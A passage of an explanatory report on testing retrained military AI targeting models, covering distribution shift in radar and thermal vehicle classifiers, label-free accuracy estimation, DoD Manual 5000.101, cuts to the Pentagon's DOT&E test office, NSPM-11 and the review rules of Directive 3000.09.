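Guessing would give 2.5%. Training at more angles did not help when the total number of images stayed the same. The figure for a 45° gap is close to Simpson's 25%, but the tasks are too different for a meaningful comparison. The study is a single-author preprint, and its networks classified vehicles in small cropped images instead of finding them in a wide scene. Still, it shows that a change in viewing angle alone can cause a drop this large.

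Changing the scene lowered accuracy even more. Networks trained on vehicles on sandstone and bare soil scored 96.8% on new images of those scenes and 22.8% on images of factories, towns and woodland. Shaya traced part of the drop to the background. With the vehicle blanked out, a network still identified it 75.6% of the time in the training scenes, but only 6.9% in the new ones. MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, has the same weakness. Networks score 99.1% on its standard test, and 73.3% when they see only a thin frame of ground around where the vehicle was. Testing on held-out images from the same collection cannot detect this reliance on background, because the backgrounds are the same.

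Shaya compared a network pretrained on ordinary photographs with one pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. They scored about the same on the standard test, at 90.8% and 91.3%. In the new scenes, the radar-pretrained network was 6 points worse in Shaya's runs but 3 points better in the benchmark's official results, which used different training settings. These results weaken Recht and colleagues' finding that models keep their ranking when conditions change.

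Shaya also found that a partial update can reduce accuracy on the vehicles it leaves out. With a 45° gap and no training images of any vehicle from the test angle, networks recognised vehicles 22.4% of the time. When most vehicle types had training images from that angle and a few did not, accuracy on those few fell to 9.0%, because the networks mostly assigned them to the types they had seen from that angle. A force that collects new images of only some vehicles may therefore make its model worse at recognising the others from the new angle, and a regression test on the old angles would not detect this.

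*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of the field, gives a physical reason why radar models are sensitive to changed conditions. Small changes in angle can alter which parts of a vehicle return the strongest echoes, and camouflage or a different configuration also changes the signal. Models that use satellite images can lose accuracy in a similar way even when no opponent is involved. In *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (2026), the model's overall accuracy fell from 64.6% to 40.2% as the test regions became less like the American farmland on which its developers had tuned it.

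### Why unlabelled images are not enough

Because unlabelled images are plentiful, researchers have tried to use them to estimate a model's accuracy. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that no such method can work for every kind of shift.

An invented example shows why. A simple thermal classifier labels every hot vehicle a tank and every cold one a truck. In the old test set, half the vehicles were tanks, 90% of the tanks were hot and so were 30% of the trucks, which made the classifier right 80% of the time. In new, unlabelled images, 84% of the vehicles are hot. Several stories fit that figure:

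| What changed | True accuracy now |
|---|---|
| The enemy sent more tanks, which now make up 90% of the vehicles | 88% |
| Hot vehicles are more common, but a hot vehicle is still a tank 75% of the time | 77% |
| Half the vehicles are still tanks, but the enemy put heaters on trucks, and 78% of trucks are now hot | 56% |

The classifier receives the same mix of hot and cold vehicles in every case, so any program that uses only the old labelled images and the new unlabelled ones must return the same accuracy estimate. That estimate will be wrong in at least two of the cases, and more images would not correct it. Garg and colleagues showed that accuracy can be worked out only if assumptions about the shift also determine how likely each label is for each new image. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the new conditions.

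Statisticians call two of these cases label shift and covariate shift. In a label shift, the frequency of each class changes, but each class looks the same as before. In a covariate shift, the mix of images changes, but each image is as likely as before to show a tank. Garg and colleagues showed that a method that is right for one gives wrong answers for the other. The heaters fit neither. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that research on estimating performance without labels still relies mainly on strong assumptions about where the change comes from.

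### Methods that estimate accuracy without labels

The oldest method is to reweight the labelled images so that their mix matches that of the new images. In the first invented test set, the old version found 28 of 30 bare tanks and 4 of 20 tyre-covered ones, a recall of 64%. If 80% of the tanks at the front now wear tyres, its expected recall is 0.2 × 93% + 0.8 × 20%, or about 35%. This assumes a covariate shift, and the old test set must contain examples of everything in the new images, including tanks with tyres.

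Another method estimates accuracy by averaging the model's own confidence scores. This works only if the scores still match the model's real chance of being right. In the Air Force's test it would presumably have given an estimate of about 90%. Zang and colleagues analysed the method mathematically and showed that it tends to overestimate accuracy under distribution shift.

Garg and colleagues estimate accuracy by counting how many new images exceed a confidence threshold. If the model was right on 900 of 1,000 labelled images from before the shift, they set the threshold so that 900 of those images exceed it. If only 700 of 1,000 new images exceed it, they estimate the new accuracy at 70%. This assumes that the share of images above the threshold keeps matching the share of correct answers. On most of their datasets, the estimate was off by an average of 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points. On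 satellite images the error was about 3 points, compared with 13 for averaging the confidence scores, even after calibrating those scores on the old data.

The method did much worse when familiar classes contained unfamiliar subtypes, such as a dog breed missing from the training photographs. In those cases, the better variant's average errors ranged from 7 to 18 points. A new launcher model within an existing "launcher" class is the same kind of problem.

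In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) measured how often pairs of networks gave the same answer on the old images and on the new ones, which requires no labels. When the networks' accuracies before and after a shift fell on a line, their rates of agreement did too, and the two lines nearly coincided. Testers can therefore fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to estimate a model's new accuracy from its old accuracy. The estimates were off by about 2 percentage points or less on most datasets where the line held, and by 1.3 points on satellite images. Where it did not hold, the error was about 5 points. A developer does not need hundreds of separate models, because versions saved during a single training run worked almost as well.

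With this method, unlike the confidence methods, testers know not to trust the estimate if the agreement between the pairs does not fall on a line. Even when it does, the estimate can be wrong, because several networks that had all learned to identify tanks by their heat would agree that the trucks with heaters were tanks. Zang and colleagues likewise note that radar detectors trained on the same data may be wrong together.

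Newer methods give better estimates but still rely on assumptions. Zang and colleagues compare a radar detector's outputs with the class proportions in its training data. In the thermal example, if half the vehicles are still tanks and the classifier labels 84% of all the vehicles as tanks, at least 34% of its answers must be wrong. The true error rate when the trucks have heaters is 44%. The method beat earlier label-free methods on measured echoes from a cargo ship and buoys, but it assumes that the class proportions have not changed much. If the enemy has sent more tanks, the same calculation would give an error rate of at least 34% for a classifier that is right 88% of the time.

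*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) notes that a model can be confident about every image while using only a few of its labels. Adding a measure of how widely predictions are spread across labels gave better accuracy estimates than confidence alone. However, a narrow spread is correct if the enemy has sent only one type of vehicle. For a release decision, overestimating accuracy is worse than underestimating it by the same amount, so *ODD* (2025) also scores methods by how often their estimate stays at or below the true accuracy.

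Testers could try only to detect that conditions have changed, without estimating how much accuracy has dropped. Current tools do this poorly on overhead images. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), methods that check one image at a time separated old from new data only moderately well, and many raised frequent false alarms. *OpenEarthSensing* (2025) found that such detectors often flag familiar objects as new when only the conditions have changed, so an alarm may be caused by either snow or a new decoy.

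### Why an opponent is harder to test against than the weather

Miller and colleagues analysed a simplified case in which each image is a point with many coordinates, and a shift moves all the points of a class in some direction. Only movement along one particular direction affects a linear classifier. With many coordinates, a random shift has almost no component along that direction, so accuracy stays close to the line. An opponent who knows the classifier can move the points exactly along the direction that affects it.

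A shift aimed at the classifier lowers accuracy far more than a random shift of the same size. For a linear classifier with 95% accuracy on 10,000 coordinates, their formula gives a 95% probability that a random shift of two standard deviations, with nothing else changed, will leave accuracy between 94.4% and 95.5%. An aimed shift of that size cuts it to 36%. Real detectors are not linear, and an opponent seldom has their weights. But crews who try several kinds of camouflage and keep whichever one stops the attacks are searching for the same direction by trial and error.

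Natural changes can be just as damaging, as Shaya's 22.8% in new scenes shows. But a force can photograph its own vehicles in snow before a war, and the snow will not change in response to an update. An opponent can, and can also attack the assumptions behind each way of estimating accuracy:

| Method | What must stay true | What an opponent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reweight old labelled images | Images that look alike show the same objects as often as before | Build decoys that look like the real vehicle |
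| Confidence threshold | The share of images above the threshold matches the share of correct answers | Use decoys that the model scores highly |
| Agreement between models | Agreement and accuracy follow the same line | Exploit a cue that all the models learned from the same data |
| Class proportions | Targets are about as common as in training | Mass vehicles in one place, or flood it with decoys |

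### What a few new labels can settle

A few labels are enough to expose a very large failure. Suppose testers can establish the truth for ten new images and require at least seven correct answers. A model that is right 25% of the time, like the Air Force's program, would pass about 0.4% of the time, while one that is right 90% of the time would pass 98.7% of the time. The images must come from ten separate sites or flights, not from one video. Ten labels cannot settle finer questions about accuracy, because even ten correct answers are compatible with an error rate as high as 26%, by the zero-failure calculation used earlier for ambulances.

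Label-free estimates are useful for deciding when to seek labels. If agreement or confidence drops, there is good reason to stop relying on the model until someone has checked it. Decoys and shared errors can leave an estimate unchanged, so a steady estimate is not a good reason to release an update.

Someone still has to find out what stood at the ten sites, from another angle, with another sensor or on the ground. Testers can avoid this by staging the change themselves, for instance by putting tyres on their own tanks and photographing them from the relevant angles. They then know every label in advance, but the result depends on how closely they copied the opponent's changes.

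## The Pentagon's manual for testing AI and the cut to its test office

It takes people to stage a change and then keep the pictures from the developer. DoD Manual 5000.101 sets the rules for that work in the American armed forces. Douglas Schmidt approved it in December 2024 as head of DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office. Less than six months later, the Secretary of Defense cut that office to about half its size.

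The manual itself has survived. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list, still included it in July 2026, with no amendments. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense.)

### Test data that developers never see

The independent test dataset has the strictest rules of the four kinds of data in the Department of Defense manual. It must not contain any items from the training, validation or shared test data, and testers may not share it with the developers.

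The independent dataset has to represent the operations the system will be used in. Testers draw on existing scenarios, such as those for defence planning, and may mix real and synthetic data. They include familiar cases, to check what the model has learned, and new ones, to see how well it performs when conditions change. They also have to allow for spurious or faulty inputs. A dataset for a vehicle detector could include bare tanks, tanks in camouflage that the developers had no pictures of, and frames from a dirty camera. Such a dataset might have exposed the weakness of Shaya's radar networks in new scenes, if the testers had thought to include factories and woodland.

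The manual also calls for the independent dataset to grow over time and for the planning documents to define how. Although planners cannot predict what new camouflage will appear, they can decide in advance how many new pictures to add, how soon, and who will take them.

Those pictures will be scarce. Suppose a brigade sends back 200 labelled pictures of tyre-covered tanks, each from a different place. If the testers keep 40 and the retrained version finds 36 of the tanks, its true recall on such tanks could still be as low as 79%, with 95% confidence. Keeping more pictures would give a tighter estimate but leave the developers fewer to train on. The manual has no rule for dividing new data between testing and training.

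The manual does create a role that could take this on. The programme manager and the test organisations must establish a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain the test datasets, and to help the test agencies choose data that the developer has not trained on. The glossary does not define the term, and the manual sets no qualifications, so a government laboratory or a contractor could presumably do the job. This is a weak point, because the programme manager usually wants the system in service and has a say in who looks after the test. The main safeguard is that the test agencies, which are separate from the developer, must hold the data back themselves.

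The manual is also unclear about which test data developers may see. One paragraph directs testers to share test datasets with developers, and a later one directs the test agencies to "withhold and reserve the test datasets" for independent testing. The later paragraph presumably refers to the independent dataset, but a contract that copied only the earlier one could give the developer all the test data.

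### What a test plan must settle about retraining

The agencies write a plan before a test. If the model will change, the plan must state when, how and how often developers train it, including any training during the test. It must also identify the testing, regression and validation processes that this training requires, and explain how changes in performance relate to earlier tests.

Planners have to consider that the same training data can produce a different model each time, as it did for Yan and colleagues. The manual mentions one method that suits the problem, differential testing, in which testers run similar programs on the same inputs and treat any difference in their outputs as a sign of a fault. After retraining, however, some differences are intended improvements, and testers need labels to tell these from new faults.

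The manual also requires testers to consider how a model's performance changes when engineers compress it or convert it to another format to fit the small computer on a drone. A regression test on the full-size model does not cover the compressed version that troops receive.

The programme manager writes down in advance the criteria that will trigger another operational test after fielding. The overall test strategy must include a plan to monitor changes in the system or its surroundings that may call for one. The test organisations must support timely detection of data drift (a change in the incoming data), automatic alerts, and a way to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if the model performs badly.

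None of this works unless someone monitors the fielded system. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage, so their teams may not have planned that far ahead. Six of the ten had identified risks in using their project in operations.

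The manual obliges people to make most of the choices that an automated pass rule needs, without making the choices for them:

| Question about an update | What the manual requires | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Which images test it? | An independent dataset that grows over time | How many new images, and how soon |
| How often may it change? | A plan that states the schedule | Any limit on the pace |
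| What counts as a regression? | A regression process in the plan | The margin, the slices and the confidence level |
| When does it need another operational test? | Written criteria from the programme manager | The criteria themselves |
| What if it fails in the field? | Support for returning to an earlier version or safer mode | Who orders the return, and what to do if the old version is worse |

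The instruction to automate "to the maximum extent possible" covers functional, regression, performance and security tests, but not the evaluation that follows. The organisations still have to analyse the data, judge whether troops can accomplish their mission with the system and keep it working, and write the reports.

The triggers could give software more influence than this division of labour suggests. If a programme manager requires another operational test only when recall drops by more than 3 points in some slice, the result of an automated test determines whether any soldier tries the new version before it goes into use. The manual does not rule this out. The arrangement would be reasonable for a small update if the slices were well chosen and the images recent, but the manual does not guarantee either condition.

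According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, instructions and manuals cover what testers must do, and guidebooks cover how to do it. The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems is for developmental testers. The Department of Defense (2025) added a guidebook for autonomous systems in September.

### Models that the manual leaves out

The manual's procedures are mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. The manual does not apply to generative AI, reinforcement learning or "other advanced types of AI", though DOT&E intended to update it when test procedures for them matured. It therefore covers a detector that finds tanks, but not a language model that ranks those tanks for attack or a drone that learned to fly by trial and error in simulation.

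In August 2026, the defence commentary website War on the Rocks reported that US Central Command had used Anthropic's language model Claude, through a targeting platform called Maven Smart System, to help generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury. When a company replaces such a model with a newer one, the military has the same problem as after retraining, but with less information, because the company chose the training data. The Pentagon's general rules on operational testing still apply, but its detailed rules on datasets and regression do not.

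### The cut to the independent test office

Congress created DOT&E in 1983. The reasons included M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun, the Sergeant York, that failed its tests, according to a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published in August. The director reports directly to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. DOT&E keeps a list of the programmes it oversees, reviews and approves their operational test documents, and decides whether a programme may depart from the manual.

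The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), which Hegseth signed on 27 May, cut the office to 30 civilian positions, with no more than one senior executive, and 15 military personnel. It ended contractor support within seven days, although the office could ask for some of it back after 60 days. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law did not require and that hampered rapid fielding. He put the savings at more than $300 million a year.

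The size of the cut depends on the starting figure. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) cites a defence official who put the previous staff at 94, including 82 civilians, which makes the cut just over half. Warren's letter quotes a GAO figure of 126 authorised civilian positions. On these figures, the office lost between 63% and 76% of its civilian posts. Salaries for even the larger number of lost posts, 96, would account for only a small part of the planned $300 million in savings, so most of it must have come from contracts and other spending.

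GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) also breaks down the civilian positions by unit, and these add up to 89 before the order:

| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
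| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office has regained some positions, but its land warfare unit, which had been the largest, has regained only one. The oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after not falling below 237 in the previous four years. Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes for each civilian position outside the front office rose from about 3.7 before the cut to 4.6 in January 2026.

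Some programmes were removed from DOT&E oversight for reasons other than a lack of staff. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports GAO's finding that some had finished testing, merged or ended, and that DOT&E decided it no longer needed to oversee others. The remaining programme staff told GAO that they had more work, often outside their expertise, and pointed to gaps in electronic warfare. GAO concluded that the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls had grown. It did not report any such case, but the office would have no record of a shortfall it missed.

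A programme that drops off DOT&E's oversight list still has to follow the manual, but DOT&E no longer approves its test plans. Much of the fastest development was never on the list. In February 2026 it included only 15 of about 110 programmes in the Pentagon's "middle tier" pathway, a streamlined process for fielding new equipment. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of such programmes. The law does require DOT&E to oversee major programmes, but a retrained vehicle detector may cost far too little to count as one.

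For a retrained model, the loss of contractors may matter as much as the loss of staff, because a regression test is only possible while somebody still has the old test cases. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, manages the Pentagon's raw test data. After the order, DOT&E's staff lost access to the central collection of that data for about two months, according to the GAO findings in Warren's letter. GAO asked whether the Pentagon should build its own repository of test data.

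Congress responded by requiring the Secretary, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. Warren and the other signatories, all members of the armed services committees, say the Pentagon is not meeting this requirement and has given no analysis to justify the cut. They also report that DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July 2026, which makes these claims harder for outsiders to check. Warren is a long-standing critic of the administration, but the letter's staffing figures and main findings come from GAO.

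In *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt and Guertin (2025), who each led the office before the cut, call for a modernised test organisation rather than a return to the old arrangement. Experienced testers would work with new tools, including AI that writes test cases. Both men have an interest in the office's reputation, but their argument fits the manual, under which software does the repeated runs and people make the choices behind those runs.

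### The order to field models faster

The AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January set the opposite priority. It directs the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, to arrange with vendors for the latest AI models to reach troops within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. The deadline applies to commercial "frontier" models, mostly language models, so it does not cover a vehicle detector that the military retrains itself, but the wider instruction to push out updates "faster than the enemy can adapt" does.

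The strategy also lists test and evaluation, along with the authority to operate, among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate. A monthly Barrier Removal Board, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, can waive any requirement not set by statute. The independent dataset, trusted agent and regression plan that a careful update depends on come from a department manual, so the board could presumably waive them wherever no law requires the same thing. It cannot waive the operational and live-fire tests that the law requires of major programmes. Sean Courtney, a Navy lieutenant, notes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, his guide for programme managers, that the 2026 act also contains binding requirements on AI, including assessment teams drawn from several specialities.

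Under the manual, the CDAO issues guidance and methods for testing AI. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the CDAO now belongs to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who is in charge of the board. The office that writes the guidance therefore answers to the official who can set test rules aside. The CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. In November, according to Soldier Systems (2026), the CDAO became the Department of War Super Intelligence Office.

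Hegseth has defended the change in terms of risk. In a speech that Air University reported in *War Department SWAT team removes barriers to efficient AI development*, he said the department now treats barriers such as test and evaluation as "operational risks". The strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Military Times reports that in November 2025 he said he meant to accept more risk in buying weapons in order to reduce the risk in using them.

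This argument is strong for a retrained model. If four in five enemy tanks are covered with tyres, the old version of the first invented detector finds about 35 of every 100 tanks. The new version finds 90% of the covered tanks and about 88 of every 100 overall. Crews are left with the worse version for each day of testing. Even an update that is clearly worse at finding bare tanks would be worth fielding at once.

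But someone has to confirm that the 90% is right. If the developer measured it on pictures that resemble the training data, it could be as misleading as the confidence scores in the Air Force's 2021 experiment. The 88 also leaves out false alarms. So the choice is often between a test that takes days and one that takes months. Checking ten new pictures would take an afternoon if someone had already arranged for people to take them. A waiver can shorten an approval, but people would still have to take the pictures.

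Critics of the strategy largely accept that the old process was too slow. The article in War on the Rocks calls the removal of non-statutory barriers long overdue, but argues that the Pentagon lacks the people, computing power and data to evaluate what it now adopts. It adds that rushed evaluation might slow adoption, because troops stop using a model if they do not know how it fails. *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise identifies the lack of proper evaluation and benchmarks as the core problem in rapid adoption.

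The test rules themselves cause some of the delay. According to Warren's letter, GAO found in December 2025 that the Pentagon's test policies often failed to reflect leading practices such as involving testers early. The think tank CNAS (2025), where Josh Wallin works, recommended that test safety policies take account of the lower risk to human life when a system has no crew, which would make testing more efficient. Such reforms would shorten the wait without reducing the evidence.

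### Test methods under NSPM-11

President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also makes "assurance", which covers testing, evaluation, validation and verification, one of its four pillars. Its definition of robustness includes performance outside the intended operating conditions, which would apply to a detector encountering tyres that were not in its training data.

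Several provisions affect updates:

- **Vendor changes.** Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company is able to materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. For a commercial model, that implies some official approval of each substantial update, though not which official gives it or on what evidence.
- **Standard test methods.** The Secretary of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Director of National Intelligence had 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. These include methods for maintaining high-security systems over time. Two White House officials review them before any publication, and some may stay classified.
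- **A test range.** A plan for computing facilities, due within 90 days, should include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

The memorandum also orders a revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

War on the Rocks objects that the memorandum neither names an office responsible for assurance nor directs any money to it. The first objection is a little too harsh, since the memorandum does assign the writing of test methods. But it gives that work to the Secretary through the NSA, which specialises in signals intelligence and security, and does not mention DOT&E. No office has the job of applying the methods to each new version. The objection about funding holds, because the test range depends on money that Congress has yet to appropriate.

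### Mystic Depot

The Pentagon has also looked for software to do part of the testing. In March 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, asked companies to propose an evaluation harness and a set of benchmarks for a project called Mystic Depot. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence was a partner. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* describes a system in which the government defines the criteria and can run any company's model against them in the same way each time. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon now relies on benchmarks that vendors supply.

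This could considerably improve the testing of retrained models. Testers could run every new version on the same benchmarks as soon as it arrived and compare it with its predecessor case by case. The earlier evaluation system on Project Maven saved testers time in the same way. If the government kept the images to itself, the harness could also hold an independent test dataset and limit how much each developer learns from repeated attempts.

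Someone would still need to supply the harness's test cases. A benchmark of bare tanks, even if run every night, would not reveal that the enemy has started putting tyres on its tanks. Reusing the benchmark would also make its results less reliable, as with any held-out test set. The solicitation concerns AI in general, and a benchmark for language models would need different questions and scoring from one for vehicle detectors.

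The Defense Innovation Unit also requires the evaluation to show whether people working with AI achieve better results than either people or AI alone, according to Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026). Testers can measure a detector's recall without a crew, but to find out whether a crew using the retrained version hits fewer wrong vehicles than one using the old version, they need crews and a way to repeat the trial for each new version.

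## Directive 3000.09: whether a retrained weapon needs a new review

Testers can show how well a retrained model performs, but some weapons also need permission from senior officials. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, specifies which weapons need this permission and when an updated weapon needs it again. The Department of Defense issued the first version in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023.

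### Which weapons need a senior review

Under the Department of Defense's current *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), whether a retrained weapon needs a new review depends mainly on who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A missile that a crew sends at five tanks on a certain road is therefore semi-autonomous. A drone that searches an area and attacks any tank of a given model is autonomous, even if it carries the same detector.

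An autonomous weapon needs two rounds of approval. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. A working group that includes lawyers, the CDAO and DOT&E advises these officials.

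Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt from this review. So are operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed drones, if they select objects rather than people as targets. The directive as a whole does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. It therefore excludes a detector on an unarmed surveillance drone and, it seems, software that proposes targets to an analyst. Many retrained targeting models will never reach the three officials for review.

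Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this can mean judgement about how, when and where to use a weapon, without manual control of each attack. People often think the directive is stricter than this. Gregory Allen's 2022 CSIS commentary, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, quotes an army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements who believed that policy forbade taking the human out of the decision. In 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

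In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The waiver clause does not cover the directive's testing rules or its requirement for a legal review, which are in other sections. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Secretary to notify Congress of each waiver. According to the text in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, the Secretary has 30 days to do so and must give the reason for the waiver, its expected duration and a description of the weapon. The duty also applies to waivers under any directive that replaces 3000.09. It might not apply if the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board set the review aside under its own powers, since the law refers only to waivers "under" the directive.

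### CSIS's question and the 2023 answer

Allen asked in 2022 whether an autonomous weapon would have to repeat the whole senior review each time it was retrained. If so, he wrote, an already formidable barrier might become insurmountable. He proposed that senior officials instead judge the process for producing new training data and the procedures for testing updates, and state in advance which new features would trigger another review. He compared this to how the car industry handles software updates.

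The directive that followed does not treat every retrained model as a new weapon. A weapon that has passed the review needs another only if one of five things has changed substantially:

- the system's algorithms
- its intended missions
- its intended operating environments
- its intended targets
- the countermeasures expected from the enemy.

The change must also be large enough "to fall outside the scope of what was previously approved". If it is, the weapon needs both rounds of approval again.

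That answers Allen's question in principle, but the directive does not define "substantially" or make clear whether "system algorithms" includes a model's weights. Retraining changes most of the weights but none of the surrounding program, so officials could disagree about whether the algorithm is new.

The directive also does not ask the officials to approve a retraining process. Before fielding, they must verify that someone will monitor changes in the environment, the incoming data and the weapon's use, and that tests have shown engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A force could meet this last condition by retraining a drone in two days, even if testing the result properly took two months.

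The directive's text does not prevent the officials from approving a weapon together with any later version that passes a stated set of tests, as regulators already do for some medical devices. The scope of the first approval would then determine how often the weapon needed a new review.

It is also unclear who decides that an update is outside that scope. The military service that owns the weapon submits it for review, and the working group advises on the need for a review only when asked. Officials must document a decision that a weapon belongs to an exempt category, but the directive does not require them to document a decision that an update falls within an earlier approval.

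Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who led the directive's revision, called the revision "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. It is hard to know how the policy works in practice. Allen wrote in 2022 that no part of the department had tried to get a weapon through the review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a spokesperson said the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as still largely unforthcoming. Congress is due to receive an annual report on approvals and deployments until the end of 2029. Outsiders cannot tell whether a retrained version of a weapon has ever gone back for a second review.

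### Three updates under the current wording

Suppose the three officials have approved a drone that searches farmland in eastern Europe and attacks one model of tank without an operator choosing each target. Its developers or users then make one of three changes.

| Change | Factor that could reopen the review | New senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| More images of the same tank | Algorithms, or countermeasures if the images show new camouflage | Probably not |
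| A missile launcher as a new target class | Intended targets | Probably, unless the approval already covered launchers |
| Use in a desert | Intended operating environment | Probably, even if nobody retrains the model |

New images of a known tank are usually collected because it now looks different, even though the missions, places and targets stay the same. If its crews have covered it in tyres, the enemy's countermeasures have changed, and updating the model could require a new review unless the original approval anticipated improvised camouflage. Whether the update needs a review does not depend on how much the model's behaviour changes, although retraining can alter many results even when the images stay the same.

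Whether a new target class needs a new review depends on how broadly the officials described the targets. An approval for "armoured vehicles" might include a tracked launcher, while an approval for one model of tank would not. A broad description avoids later reviews but lets developers add vehicles that nobody had tested when the officials signed. Whether or not a new review is needed, training on the new class can make the model less accurate on the old ones.

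The directive is strongest when a weapon moves to a new operating area. Regression tests start when developers produce a new version, so they would miss a drone that moves from fields to desert with its weights unchanged. A new scene alone can ruin a model's accuracy, as it did for Shaya's radar networks. Because the directive lists the environment as a factor, the move itself can warrant a review. Commanders must also use a weapon in a way that is consistent with its testing and approval, so they have reason to ask where it was tested.

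If an operator selected each tank, the drone would be semi-autonomous and none of the three changes would need a senior review.

### Retesting and the "operating state"

The directive's testing rules cover more weapons than its senior review. They also apply to semi-autonomous weapons, however the Pentagon bought them and whether or not they are on DOT&E's oversight list. After a weapon's initial operational test, any further change must go through appropriate testing, as DOT&E directs, to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". Engineers would call this a regression test, although the directive does not use the word "regression". Testers should use automated tools whenever feasible.

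This regression test is narrower than a force would want. The directive does not define a critical safety feature. Not targeting ambulances would presumably qualify, but finding bare tanks might not, so the hypothetical update that missed five bare tanks could pass. Other clauses require weapons to work as expected against an enemy who adapts, and require monitoring to show when a change calls for more testing. None of these clauses sets a margin or a confidence level.

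The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, summarises the rule more firmly, saying that any change to a weapon's operating state, "for example, due to machine learning", would mean testing the weapon again. The directive itself does not mention machine learning. It defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system" and requires additional testing of new or revised states, as DOT&E directs. A change to the state transition matrix, which describes how the system can move from one state to another, may require a new operational test of the whole weapon.

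These terms suit software whose engineers have written down its states. The invented drone might have four: searching, tracking, attacking and returning. Retraining its detector doesn't add or remove states, but it does change which images move the drone from searching to tracking. If the matrix lists only which moves are possible, retraining doesn't change it and the clause never applies. If the matrix holds the probability of each move, nearly every retraining changes it, and any weekly update could require a full operational test. The directive's wording allows both readings. The Congressional Research Service's summary is closer to the second, but DOT&E decides.

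### The order to reissue the directive

NSPM-11, a White House memorandum that President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. It also orders a yearly review to keep the directive up to date with what AI systems can do. No new version had been publicly reported by early December, so the 2023 wording remains the best guide. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024 requires the Secretary to tell the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain it, so Congress should learn of a revision even if the department does not announce it.

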